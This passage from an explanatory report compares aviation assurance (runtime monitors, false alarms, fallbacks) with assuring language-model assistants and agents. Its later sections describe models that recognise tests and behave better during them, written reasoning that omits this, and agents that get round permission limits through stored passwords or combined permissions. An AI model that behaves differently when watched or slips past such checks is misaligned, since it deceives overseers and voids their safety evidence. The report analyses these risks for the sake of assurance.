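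There is no such shortcut for perception. If a network reports that the runway is clear, a monitor can confirm this only by checking whether anything is on the runway, which is the network's own task. If a simple program could do that reliably from the same image, the aircraft would not need the network. Cofer questions more generally whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. Christensen and colleagues' safety nets avoid this problem because a table already lists the correct advice, but no such table exists for camera images or a language model's replies.

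Paul and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for their hypothetical level A runway alignment system. A perception unit has no information beyond the data used to develop it, so it cannot detect when its answer to an ordinary-looking image is wrong. They therefore rely on comparing the outputs of three units, although darkness could affect all three cameras and cause the same error in each unit.

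A monitor can check whether the input is unusual instead of whether the answer is right. An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an image resembles those used in training. Valentin and colleagues built a detector that checks inside the network for features related to the runway. They argue that this can reveal problems that other monitors miss, because a network may fail to pick out the features it needs even when the image is well within the operational design domain (ODD) and several networks agree on it.

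A monitor has to accept or reject each image, so the detector's 96% score for ranking runway images above images without runway corners does not by itself show that it is good enough. If the scores for both kinds of image follow bell curves of equal width, a 96% ranking score would allow the following choices.

| Good images wrongly rejected | Bad images caught |
|---|---|
| 5% | 80% |
| 1% | 56% |
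| 0.1% | 27% |

These figures are only illustrative because the real scores may follow other curves, but they show how far a good ranking score can be from the one-in-a-million failure rate in the earlier calculation. Identifying unfamiliar images is also different from identifying wrong answers, because a network may correctly find a runway in an unusual sunset and misplace the runway's corners in an image that looks ordinary.

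Another option is predictive uncertainty, in which the network also estimates how large its error is likely to be. For each runway corner, it might output a position and a range of plus or minus one pixel. If the ranges are meant to contain the true position 90% of the time, engineers can check on test images that they do. The system could then reject an estimate whose range is too wide.

This works only if the network outputs a wide range when its error is large. The 90% figure is an average over the test images, and in unfamiliar light the network might misplace a corner by six pixels while outputting a range of one pixel. The same weights produce both the corner position and the error estimate, so both can be wrong at once.

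Geometry provides a more independent check. Valentin and colleagues cite 2025 work on vision-based landing that tested whether the predicted points were consistent with one another. Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, but the camera's position and orientation involve only six unknowns. If the network misplaces one corner, there is usually no camera position or orientation from which a runway of the known size would produce those four points. A conventional program can calculate this without recognising a runway.

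The check can still pass when all four points are wrong in a consistent way. For example, the network might find the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, or shift every corner slightly in the same direction. Either error would produce a believable but wrong position.

Independent sensors offer the strongest protection against such errors. Satellite navigation could show that the aircraft was lined up with the wrong runway, and radar could detect an obstacle hidden by glare. But a monitor that compares two sensors can be only as precise as the less precise one. If satellite positions can be wrong by 10 metres, the monitor will detect that the aircraft is lined up with a parallel runway hundreds of metres away, but not a dangerous 5-metre drift towards the runway's edge.

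The monitor may also be unavailable when the aircraft most needs the network. An airline might want vision-based landing because satellite signals can be jammed or lost, but a monitor that depends on those signals will not work without them. Under F3269's definition of coverage, the network should then not be in control unless the designer has provided another monitor.

### False alarms

A monitor that switches to the fallback more readily can catch more errors, but it will also interrupt a network that is working well. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

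They also measured what pilots would regard as interference. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In a dive like the student's, at more than 900 feet per second, the aircraft travels roughly 1,400 feet in 1.5 seconds. The margin for errors in the terrain map, the sensors and the predicted path has to fit within those 1.5 seconds.

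False alarms can also cause accidents, so the loss rate needs another term:

loss rate = unsafe demands × P(protection fails) + false alarms × P(the fallback causes an accident)

Suppose the first term is 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the taxiing monitor also stops the aircraft needlessly once every ten hours, and one in 10,000 of those stops leads to a collision with an aircraft landing behind it, the second term is 10⁻⁵ per hour. The false alarms would then cause ten times as many losses as the errors that get past the monitor. ASTM therefore recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate.

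Requiring several warnings in a row, as Paul and colleagues' system does, reduces false alarms but delays the response. If the taxiing monitor waited five seconds before braking, it would have to start counting 119 metres before the line instead of switching at 32.7 metres.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a gentler intervention, a filter that changes the network's command only as much as safety requires. In the taxiing example, such a filter could limit the speed to √(2bd), the highest speed at which the aircraft can still stop before the line. At 16 metres from the line, the limit would be 8 m/s. The aircraft would slow gradually, and intervening slightly early would do little harm. The filter could also avoid the rapid switching between controllers that occurs if a monitor returns control as soon as the aircraft is back inside the threshold.

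### When there is no safe fallback

A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an airliner in flight cannot. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling as a safe fallback for fixed-wing aircraft, which works while there is enough fuel and clear airspace. During takeoff, stopping is safe only up to a certain speed, above which the aircraft must continue. A monitor for a network that decides whether to abort a takeoff would therefore need two fallbacks and a reliable way to choose between them.

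The hardest cases are those where losing the function is as dangerous as a wrong answer. Paul and colleagues classify both misleading steering data after touchdown and the total loss of that data as catastrophic. A monitor that rejected every doubtful image would only replace one catastrophic failure with another. Their input filter has this weakness because it protects the network from unfamiliar images by leaving the system without an output.

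Such a system would need a fallback that can keep the aircraft on the runway without the network, perhaps by following radio or satellite guidance. Engineers would have to verify the fallback to level A and show that it works in conditions where the cameras fail. The aircraft could then use the fallback on every landing, so the network would be worth adding only for better performance or for airports without the guidance, where the fallback would be unavailable.

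## What transfers to general-purpose models

The taxiing monitor works because its designers can say exactly what it has to prevent, which is the aircraft crossing a line. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, serves many tasks that its developers did not specify when they trained it, so no single limit covers them all. The problem is harder when the model acts as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps and using tools such as databases, email or other programs.

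### Seven conditions

Aviation assurance depends on seven things: a stated function, a bounded domain, a frozen configuration, test data that represent actual use, a checkable unsafe state, a safe fallback and an independent authority. A hypothetical maintenance assistant illustrates how many of these a language model can supply.

In the confined version, a mechanic types in a fault message, and the model searches the approved manuals for the aircraft type and returns up to three likely causes, each with a manual page. In the open version, the mechanic asks the same model to get the aircraft ready for tomorrow, and it can also read maintenance records, order parts, edit work instructions and run code.

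| Condition | Confined assistant | Open agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated function | Find the procedures that fit a fault | Whatever the user asks |
| Bounded domain | Listed aircraft types, fault messages and manual revisions | Any text, file or tool result it meets |
| Frozen configuration | Possible if the airline controls the model version, instructions and manuals | Tools, records and websites change between runs |
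| Representative test data | Past faults with known repairs | No list of future tasks to sample from |
| Checkable unsafe state | In part: a program can confirm that the page exists and applies to the aircraft | Only for particular actions, such as releasing an aircraft for flight |
| Safe fallback | The mechanic uses the manual | Depends on what the agent has already done |
| Independent authority | The authority that oversees the airline | None that approves the model for every use |

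The confined assistant does well, but freezing it requires fixing more than the weights, because its answers also depend on the system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of each request), the search program and the manuals. If the airline rents the model over the internet, the supplier might suddenly replace it. The airline would need a contract that fixes the model version, and a record of every other part.

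Even then, the model can still write poems and computer programs. EASA's objective on deactivating unused functions is hard to meet inside the model, but the airline can achieve much of its purpose with a conventional program that checks the model's output. If that program accepts only page references from a list of 5,000 approved procedures, no other output can reach the mechanic, and the model can do harm only by choosing the wrong page. Letting the model summarise the procedure in its own words would give up most of this protection.

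The open agent is much harder to assure. With ten tools and a task of 20 steps, it could choose among 10²⁰ sequences of tools, not counting the different inputs it could give each one. Tests of single steps are also a poor guide to performance on the whole task. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 20 steps are right only 82% of the time. A real agent may correct some errors and compound others, so developers have to test whole tasks, but they can't know in advance which tasks users will invent.

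### Language models in aviation so far

EASA is approaching language models through confined uses. Its first regulatory proposal on AI leaves out generative models, but *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that they are among the planned extensions. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, group language models with hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with reasoning from an explicit knowledge base. That label suits an assistant connected to manuals better than a language model alone, which has no such knowledge base. The slides also list troubleshooting support as a use in aircraft maintenance.

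According to mefby, the proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper brings large language models into scope and allows off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality, with careful evaluation of their performance. It covers systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts, so a general-purpose model can enter aviation if someone first gives it a particular job. Artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any job, "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

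A maintenance assistant would usually be a tool that an approved organisation uses on the ground rather than equipment on the aircraft, so DO-178C would not apply to it directly. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific conference, EASA proposes that such a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Under this proposal, if people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

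This test is stricter than it looks because a citation lets the mechanic check only part of the answer. A mechanic who opens the cited page can confirm that the procedure is genuine and fits the aircraft, but can't tell from it whether the assistant left out a likelier cause. Checking that would mean diagnosing the fault independently, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

The quality of the check can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose 2% of the assistant's suggestions are wrong and mechanics catch 90% of these errors, so 0.2% of all suggestions are errors that the mechanics miss. If the mechanics check less carefully after a year of mostly good answers and catch only half of the errors, that figure rises fivefold to 1%. EASA warns in the same paper that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants authorities to ask whether the expected human role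 is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

Lufthansa Group has studied an assistant of this kind with the regulator. EASA's AI conference agenda (2025) lists an innovation partnership contract called "Investigation of an LLM-based troubleshooting assistant", which Lufthansa Group speakers were to present on 28 August. The agenda contains no results. It shows that EASA and Lufthansa Group considered the use worth investigating, but not that the assistant met a set of objectives.

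In *High legal certainty when using AI in maintenance*, the Lufthansa subsidiary Lufthansa Industry Solutions says that the testing company TÜV SÜD and the firm Calvin Risk evaluated its AI Maintenance Assistant, and that the assistant already meets key parts of the EU AI Act. This is the vendor's own account, and compliance with a general AI law is different from aviation approval. It is also unclear whether this is the assistant in the EASA project.

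Other projects bring language models closer to the cockpit. Lufthansa Group describes a future quick reference handbook for pilots that adds airline and manufacturer documents to an existing GPT model. Dubois reports in *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* that Airbus expects its partnership with the French AI company Mistral to improve maintenance documents and in-flight assistance. Ryan reports that the ten finalists in EASA's AI competition in September 2026 included FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says that the pilot still makes the decision and can trace the software's reasoning.

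A pilot's assistant and a mechanic's assistant might use the same model and documents but need different evidence. A mechanic can spend ten minutes checking a page, but a pilot with smoke in the cockpit may have only seconds, so the pilot's formal authority to decide provides much less protection against the assistant's errors.

Restricting a model's source material helps, but the model still needs testing. Aviation Week's *Web Manuals Says New AI Tool Can Help Increase Safety* describes Amelia, an assistant that searches only the manuals available to its user and summarises what it finds. Lidgard of Web Manuals expects "no room for hallucinations", meaning invented content, but accepts that errors remain possible. For example, a manual might tell a mechanic to replace a valve if the pressure is still low after a second test. If the summary leaves out the second test, the mechanic could replace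 a good valve even though the assistant invented nothing. In another procedure, the summary could omit a safety warning.

EASA (2026) invited industry to present further work on language models at this year's conference. These projects show demand and some regulatory interest, but none of the published descriptions contains the error rates an assessor would need.

### Specifications, benchmarks and system cards

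Developers of general-purpose models already produce documents that resemble parts of a certification file. The closest equivalent to high-level requirements is a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the developer wants its model to act.

Some provisions in such documents can work as requirements because a tester can check them, such as a rule against revealing one customer's data to another. Others call for judgement, for example when a model has to balance usefulness against a small risk of harm. If two trained reviewers disagree about one answer in ten, a claim that the model complies 99.9% of the time has no clear meaning. General-purpose models, like smaller networks, also have nothing between the specification and the weights that a reviewer could read as a detailed design.

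General-purpose models are tested with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, instead of by coverage. Coverage is measured against a known total, so Stefani and colleagues could report that their collision-avoidance data reached 2,001 of 76,416 relevant combinations. There is no such total for the questions users will ask a general-purpose model, so a benchmark of 1,000 questions tests an unknown share of them. Published questions can also end up in the training text, which breaks the separation between training and test data that EASA requires.

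Benchmarks remain useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but they are much stronger evidence when built for one use. The airline would learn more about the confined assistant by testing it on a few thousand past faults from the airline's own fleet than from a high score on a general engineering exam.

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results. It resembles the summary that a DO-178C applicant submits at the end of a project, except that the applicant reports against an agreed plan and a fixed list of objectives. The developer of a general-purpose model largely chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Candid cards reveal serious failures, but a reader may not notice that the developer never ran an important test. An assessor with a list of 71 objectives would notice if one had not been addressed.

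### Safety cases and the European code

A safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, could supply some of the missing structure. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for AI systems in the US Department of Defense. Its top-level claim is that a system, "while operating within its defined scope", will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers plan how to support this claim, gather the evidence and obtain approval. To keep the case valid, they then have to recheck it periodically and after relevant changes.

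The claim depends largely on the words "defined scope". For the confined assistant, the airline can list the aircraft types, users and permitted outputs. For a model that anyone may use for anything, the scope is either too wide to support the claim or too vague to exclude anything.

Developers can narrow the claim to a particular harm instead of a particular use. They might argue that a model does not give meaningful help in making a biological weapon, either because it lacks the knowledge or because safeguards block the answers. Aviation has a rough counterpart to the argument from inability. If an autopilot's motor is too weak to overpower the pilot, the pilot can overcome a wrong command from its software. But hardware fixes the motor's strength, while a model's abilities depend on its prompts, tools and further training. A more skilled user may later draw out a dangerous ability that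 testers could not.

Kapusta and colleagues also describe how separate reviews can miss a shared problem. A safety board might confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, and a security team might test its ordinary software, without either noticing that a manipulated input could make the robot move dangerously. A safety case can bring these reviews into one argument, but it does not guarantee that anyone will think of the manipulated input.

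The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is closer to a means of compliance. Providers can choose to follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and its safety provisions concern models that could pose large-scale risks to society. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's commitment on responsibility within a company. Providers must assign four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and risk assurance. They must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

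The publication relates these measures to good practice in other safety-critical industries. The separation of roles resembles that in DO-178C, which for many objectives requires someone other than the author to check the work. In both cases, the checker and the author may work for the same company, but an aircraft maker must then convince an authority before the aircraft enters service. The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models but does not approve each model before release. Assigning the roles also does not settle how much evidence the person in charge of risk assurance should demand.

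### Applying aviation's rules to documents

Zietsman argues that aviation's requirements do not work for AI systems themselves but can still apply to the documents that govern them, such as system prompts, company policies and instruction files for coding agents. These documents are fixed texts, so a reviewer can examine them before anyone runs the model.

Each document should link its claims to evidence, state when it stops being valid, and define what counts as sufficient proof. For example, the instruction "review outputs before accepting them" does not specify what a mechanic should check. A better instruction would list the criteria and what to do when an output fails them.

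The most useful part of the proposal comes from DO-330, the aviation standard for qualifying software tools. When a company wants to reuse a qualified tool, the standard distinguishes three situations, which would apply to the maintenance assistant roughly as follows:

| Situation | Rule in DO-330 | Maintenance example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant has changed | No new qualification | The same version, manuals and fleet |
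| Only the environment has changed | The applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent | The assistant moves to another server |
| The tool has changed | New qualification, limited by an analysis of what the change affects | The supplier releases a new model |

The burden of proof lies with the applicant. An airline that adopted this rule could not assume from a higher benchmark score that a newer model was at least as safe as the old one. Retraining can alter behaviour anywhere, so the effect of the change would be harder to analyse than for ordinary software, and the airline would probably have to repeat most of its tests. Repeating them is practical for one function with a prepared test set.

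Zietsman adds that a document can expire because an assumption has failed, even without a particular event. For instance, a document may be based on the assumption that mechanics know the aircraft well enough to question a strange answer from an assistant. If experienced staff gradually leave, that assumption fails without any change to the software.

The paper's statistics are less persuasive than this reasoning. Zietsman scored 34 governance documents on seven principles, worth one point each, and 32 of them (94%) fell below 3.5. In an earlier version with five principles and a threshold of 2.5, the figure was 37%. Part of the increase arose because every document scored zero on whether it states when it expires, so each needed 58% of the remaining points (3.5 of six) to reach the threshold, instead of half.

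Zietsman designed the scoring system, and five AI models from two families did the rating. Models in the same family may share blind spots. The zero for expiry dates is still fairly believable, because a reader can easily see whether a document contains one. No one has yet shown that documents with low scores lead to more failures, so it is unclear whether the scores matter. Zietsman acknowledges this, and also acknowledges the circularity of using one's own instrument to find the gap it was designed to measure.

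A deeper problem is that a system prompt is just another input to the model, which may or may not follow it. In conventional software, complete requirements improve safety because developers then show that the code satisfies them. Zietsman concedes that a complete document cannot constrain the model and claims only that it gives people a trigger for review. Rushby's conclusion that flight software fails because of bad requirements lends the proposal some support, but those failures occur because the software implements its requirements so reliably.

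### How far the analogy should go

People who want aviation-style objectives for AI can point to practices that don't depend on how the software works. A developer of any model can record the exact version it tested, assign independent reviewers, report failures and repeat the tests after a change. Kapusta and colleagues observe that much of the existing literature on safety and risk "is often ignored for AI systems". They also argue that clear requirements can speed up adoption, because developers currently lose time when they are unsure what evidence they need.

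Sceptics reply that aviation is an unusually orderly setting. Kapusta and colleagues note that a passenger jet is unlikely to land on a highway, but a self-driving car is expected to avoid a collision if one does. A language model open to the public encounters stranger situations than a self-driving car, and some of its users are trying to make it fail. DO-178C addresses unintentional errors by developers. An attacker who finds one harmful prompt can reuse it many times, so we can learn little about deliberate misuse from a failure rate measured on ordinary requests.

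Another objection is that standards take too long to write. The joint aviation committee began work in 2019 and still hasn't published a standard for frozen networks, while developers of language models release new versions every few months. A fixed list of objectives could be out of date by the time it is published. Worse, companies might satisfy the objectives only on paper and present the result as proof of safety.

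EASA suggests that authorities develop common questions, and does not ask others to copy its rules unchanged. One such question is "What should the system not be used for?" An airline can answer this for a maintenance assistant, but the developer of the underlying model can answer only in broad terms because it doesn't know where customers will use the model.

The sceptics' objections therefore hold against approving a general-purpose model once for all uses. They are much weaker against assuring a particular use, where the airline can state a function and limit what the model can do. But the airline did not train the model, so it needs information from the supplier about training data, known failures and version changes. Without it, the assurance of even a well-bounded use would rest mainly on the airline's own tests.

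### Tests that a model can recognise

Those tests are based on the assumption that a component behaves in service as it did in testing. That assumption can fail even for conventional machines. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Someone had written that function, so a reviewer with access to the code could have found it. If a language model learns to behave differently during tests, there may be no line of code that shows a reviewer this behaviour.

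A frozen model can detect a test only from its input, which often contains clues such as a made-up company, a suspiciously convenient password or a story in which every detail leads towards one temptation. Training text includes many descriptions of AI tests, and developers report that models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like an evaluation. After writing this, a model may behave better than it otherwise would.

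The effect on the statistics is similar to that of testing an image classifier in clear weather and using it in snow, except that here the act of testing creates the difference. Suppose an agent oversteps its permissions in 0.1% of tasks when it recognises a test and in 5% when it does not. These numbers are invented. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

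If it mistakes only 1% of real tasks for tests, the rate in service is about 4.95%, more than eight times as high.

Testers could set aside every run in which the model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, and measure the violation rate in the rest. In 1,000 tests, that would leave 100 runs with about five violations, which gives the correct rate of 5%. This works only if the written reasoning mentions every test the model recognises. If it omits half of the 900 recognised tests, the remaining group grows to 550 runs with between five and six violations, and the estimate falls to 1%.

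A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently, so frequent suspicion does not by itself invalidate the test. Developers can run matched pairs of scenarios, with and without the clues that reveal a test, and compare the results. A difference shows that the clues affect the model's behaviour. If there is no difference, the model may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, or it may have noticed clues that the testers failed to remove.

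Testing on real work avoids much of this, because genuine inputs contain no signs of an artificial test. Pilots may fly more carefully when an examiner is watching, so airlines also analyse recorded data from ordinary flights. EASA's proposed Issue 03 allows for something similar, which mefby describes as "shadow operations" that gather real-world data. The maintenance assistant could receive every new fault for six months while mechanics worked without seeing its answers. The airline would then compare those answers with the repairs that fixed the faults.

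The open agent is harder to shadow. The trial is no longer harmless if the airline lets the agent's actions take effect, but if the airline blocks them, the agent may detect that the part it ordered never arrived. Testers can simulate the replies of other systems, but each simulated reply could also reveal to the agent that it is in a trial.

### Safeguards compared with Simplex

If tests cannot establish that an agent behaves well, its users can try to limit the damage, as Simplex does with a verified monitor and fallback. Common safeguards include classifier models that check outputs for harmful content, limits on the actions an agent can take, and human approval.

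| | Simplex monitor | Output classifier | Permission limit | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the decision | Position, speed and a proved rule | Patterns learned from examples | A list of permitted actions | A person's judgement |
| Can engineers verify it? | Yes, if the rule is simple | Only by sampling | Yes | Only by studying people at work |
| Response | Hands control to a verified fallback | Blocks or replaces the answer | Refuses the action | Refuses, changes or delays the action |
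| Typical gap | Wrong sensor data | Unfamiliar wording | Harm through permitted actions | Haste and misplaced trust |

An output classifier most resembles a monitor, but it is a learned component, and Simplex depends on a monitor that isn't. It may also share training data with the model it checks. False alarms limit its use further. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of dangerous answers but wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. It will block about 500 harmless answers for every dangerous one it stops. A company may accept that for questions about weapons, where the harm is enormous, but not for all maintenance queries.

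Permission limits come closest to the aviation design. A short conventional program can let the agent read maintenance records but prevent it from signing the form that releases an aircraft for flight. Engineers can write requirements for this program, trace its code to them and test it thoroughly. As with the taxiing monitor, the argument holds regardless of the agent's intentions or skill, provided the agent has no other way to sign, such as using a stored password to log in as a mechanic.

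Permission limits cannot prevent errors in the content of a permitted action. An agent that may only write recommendations can still recommend the wrong valve. Permissions that are harmless separately can also create a risk together. For example, an agent that can both read confidential records and send email could leak those records. Engineers therefore have to examine combinations of permissions, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each new tool.

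Human approval can catch errors that no simple rule describes, if the reviewer has the time and information to judge. If an agent asks for approval 600 times in an eight-hour shift, the reviewer has at most 48 seconds for each request. Asking only about important actions gives the reviewer more time, but someone has to decide in advance which actions are important.

For highly automated systems, the proposed Issue 03 considers replacing the person who monitors the system. According to mefby, a separate "operational oversight system" would imitate human oversight. If that system were a second language model, an assessor would have to ask whether it makes the same mistakes as the model it oversees, as with the two networks in the runway sign classifier.

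### Undoing an action and stopping

Users often let an agent act freely as long as someone can undo what it does. An action is reversible in this sense only if a person notices the error and can restore the earlier state before any harm occurs. An airline can restore a deleted maintenance record if it keeps a backup, but it can't undo sending confidential data to a stranger, even if the stranger agrees to delete the message.

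The agent's mistakes have to be caught while they can still be reversed, just as the taxiing aircraft's monitor has to intervene while the brakes can still work. Suppose the agent orders a part that the airline can cancel within 30 minutes. If a buyer reviews new orders every 20 minutes and can cancel at once, a mistaken order is recoverable. If the buyer reviews them every four hours, most mistaken orders will be past the deadline. The release of an aircraft with a wrong repair can be reversed only until takeoff.

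Whether a system can stop safely also depends on when it stops. The confined assistant can refuse to answer at almost any time, because the mechanic still has the manual and the aircraft can stay on the ground. Refusing mainly causes delay. An agent that stops halfway through a task, however, may leave things worse than before. If it moves a maintenance record by deleting the old entry and then writing a new one, stopping between the two steps loses the record. Database engineers prevent this by grouping steps into a transaction, which either completes or has no effect. No such mechanism exists for a phone call, a payment that has cleared or a pump that a mechanic has already removed on the agent's instructions.

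A refusal can be harmful too. If a pilot relies on an assistant for emergency procedures and it declines to answer, the pilot loses time and must search a handbook under pressure. The previous section's rule for aircraft applies to language models with little change. If losing a function is dangerous, the designers must provide another way to perform it.

Mechanics' ability to diagnose faults without the assistant can deteriorate through lack of use. The ethics assessment in Waller's slides includes the risk of de-skilling. Mechanics who have used an assistant for five years may find faults more slowly without it, and new mechanics may never have learned to work without one. An airline could have its mechanics diagnose one fault in twenty without the assistant. This would keep them in practice and provide new cases, with independent answers, for testing the assistant.
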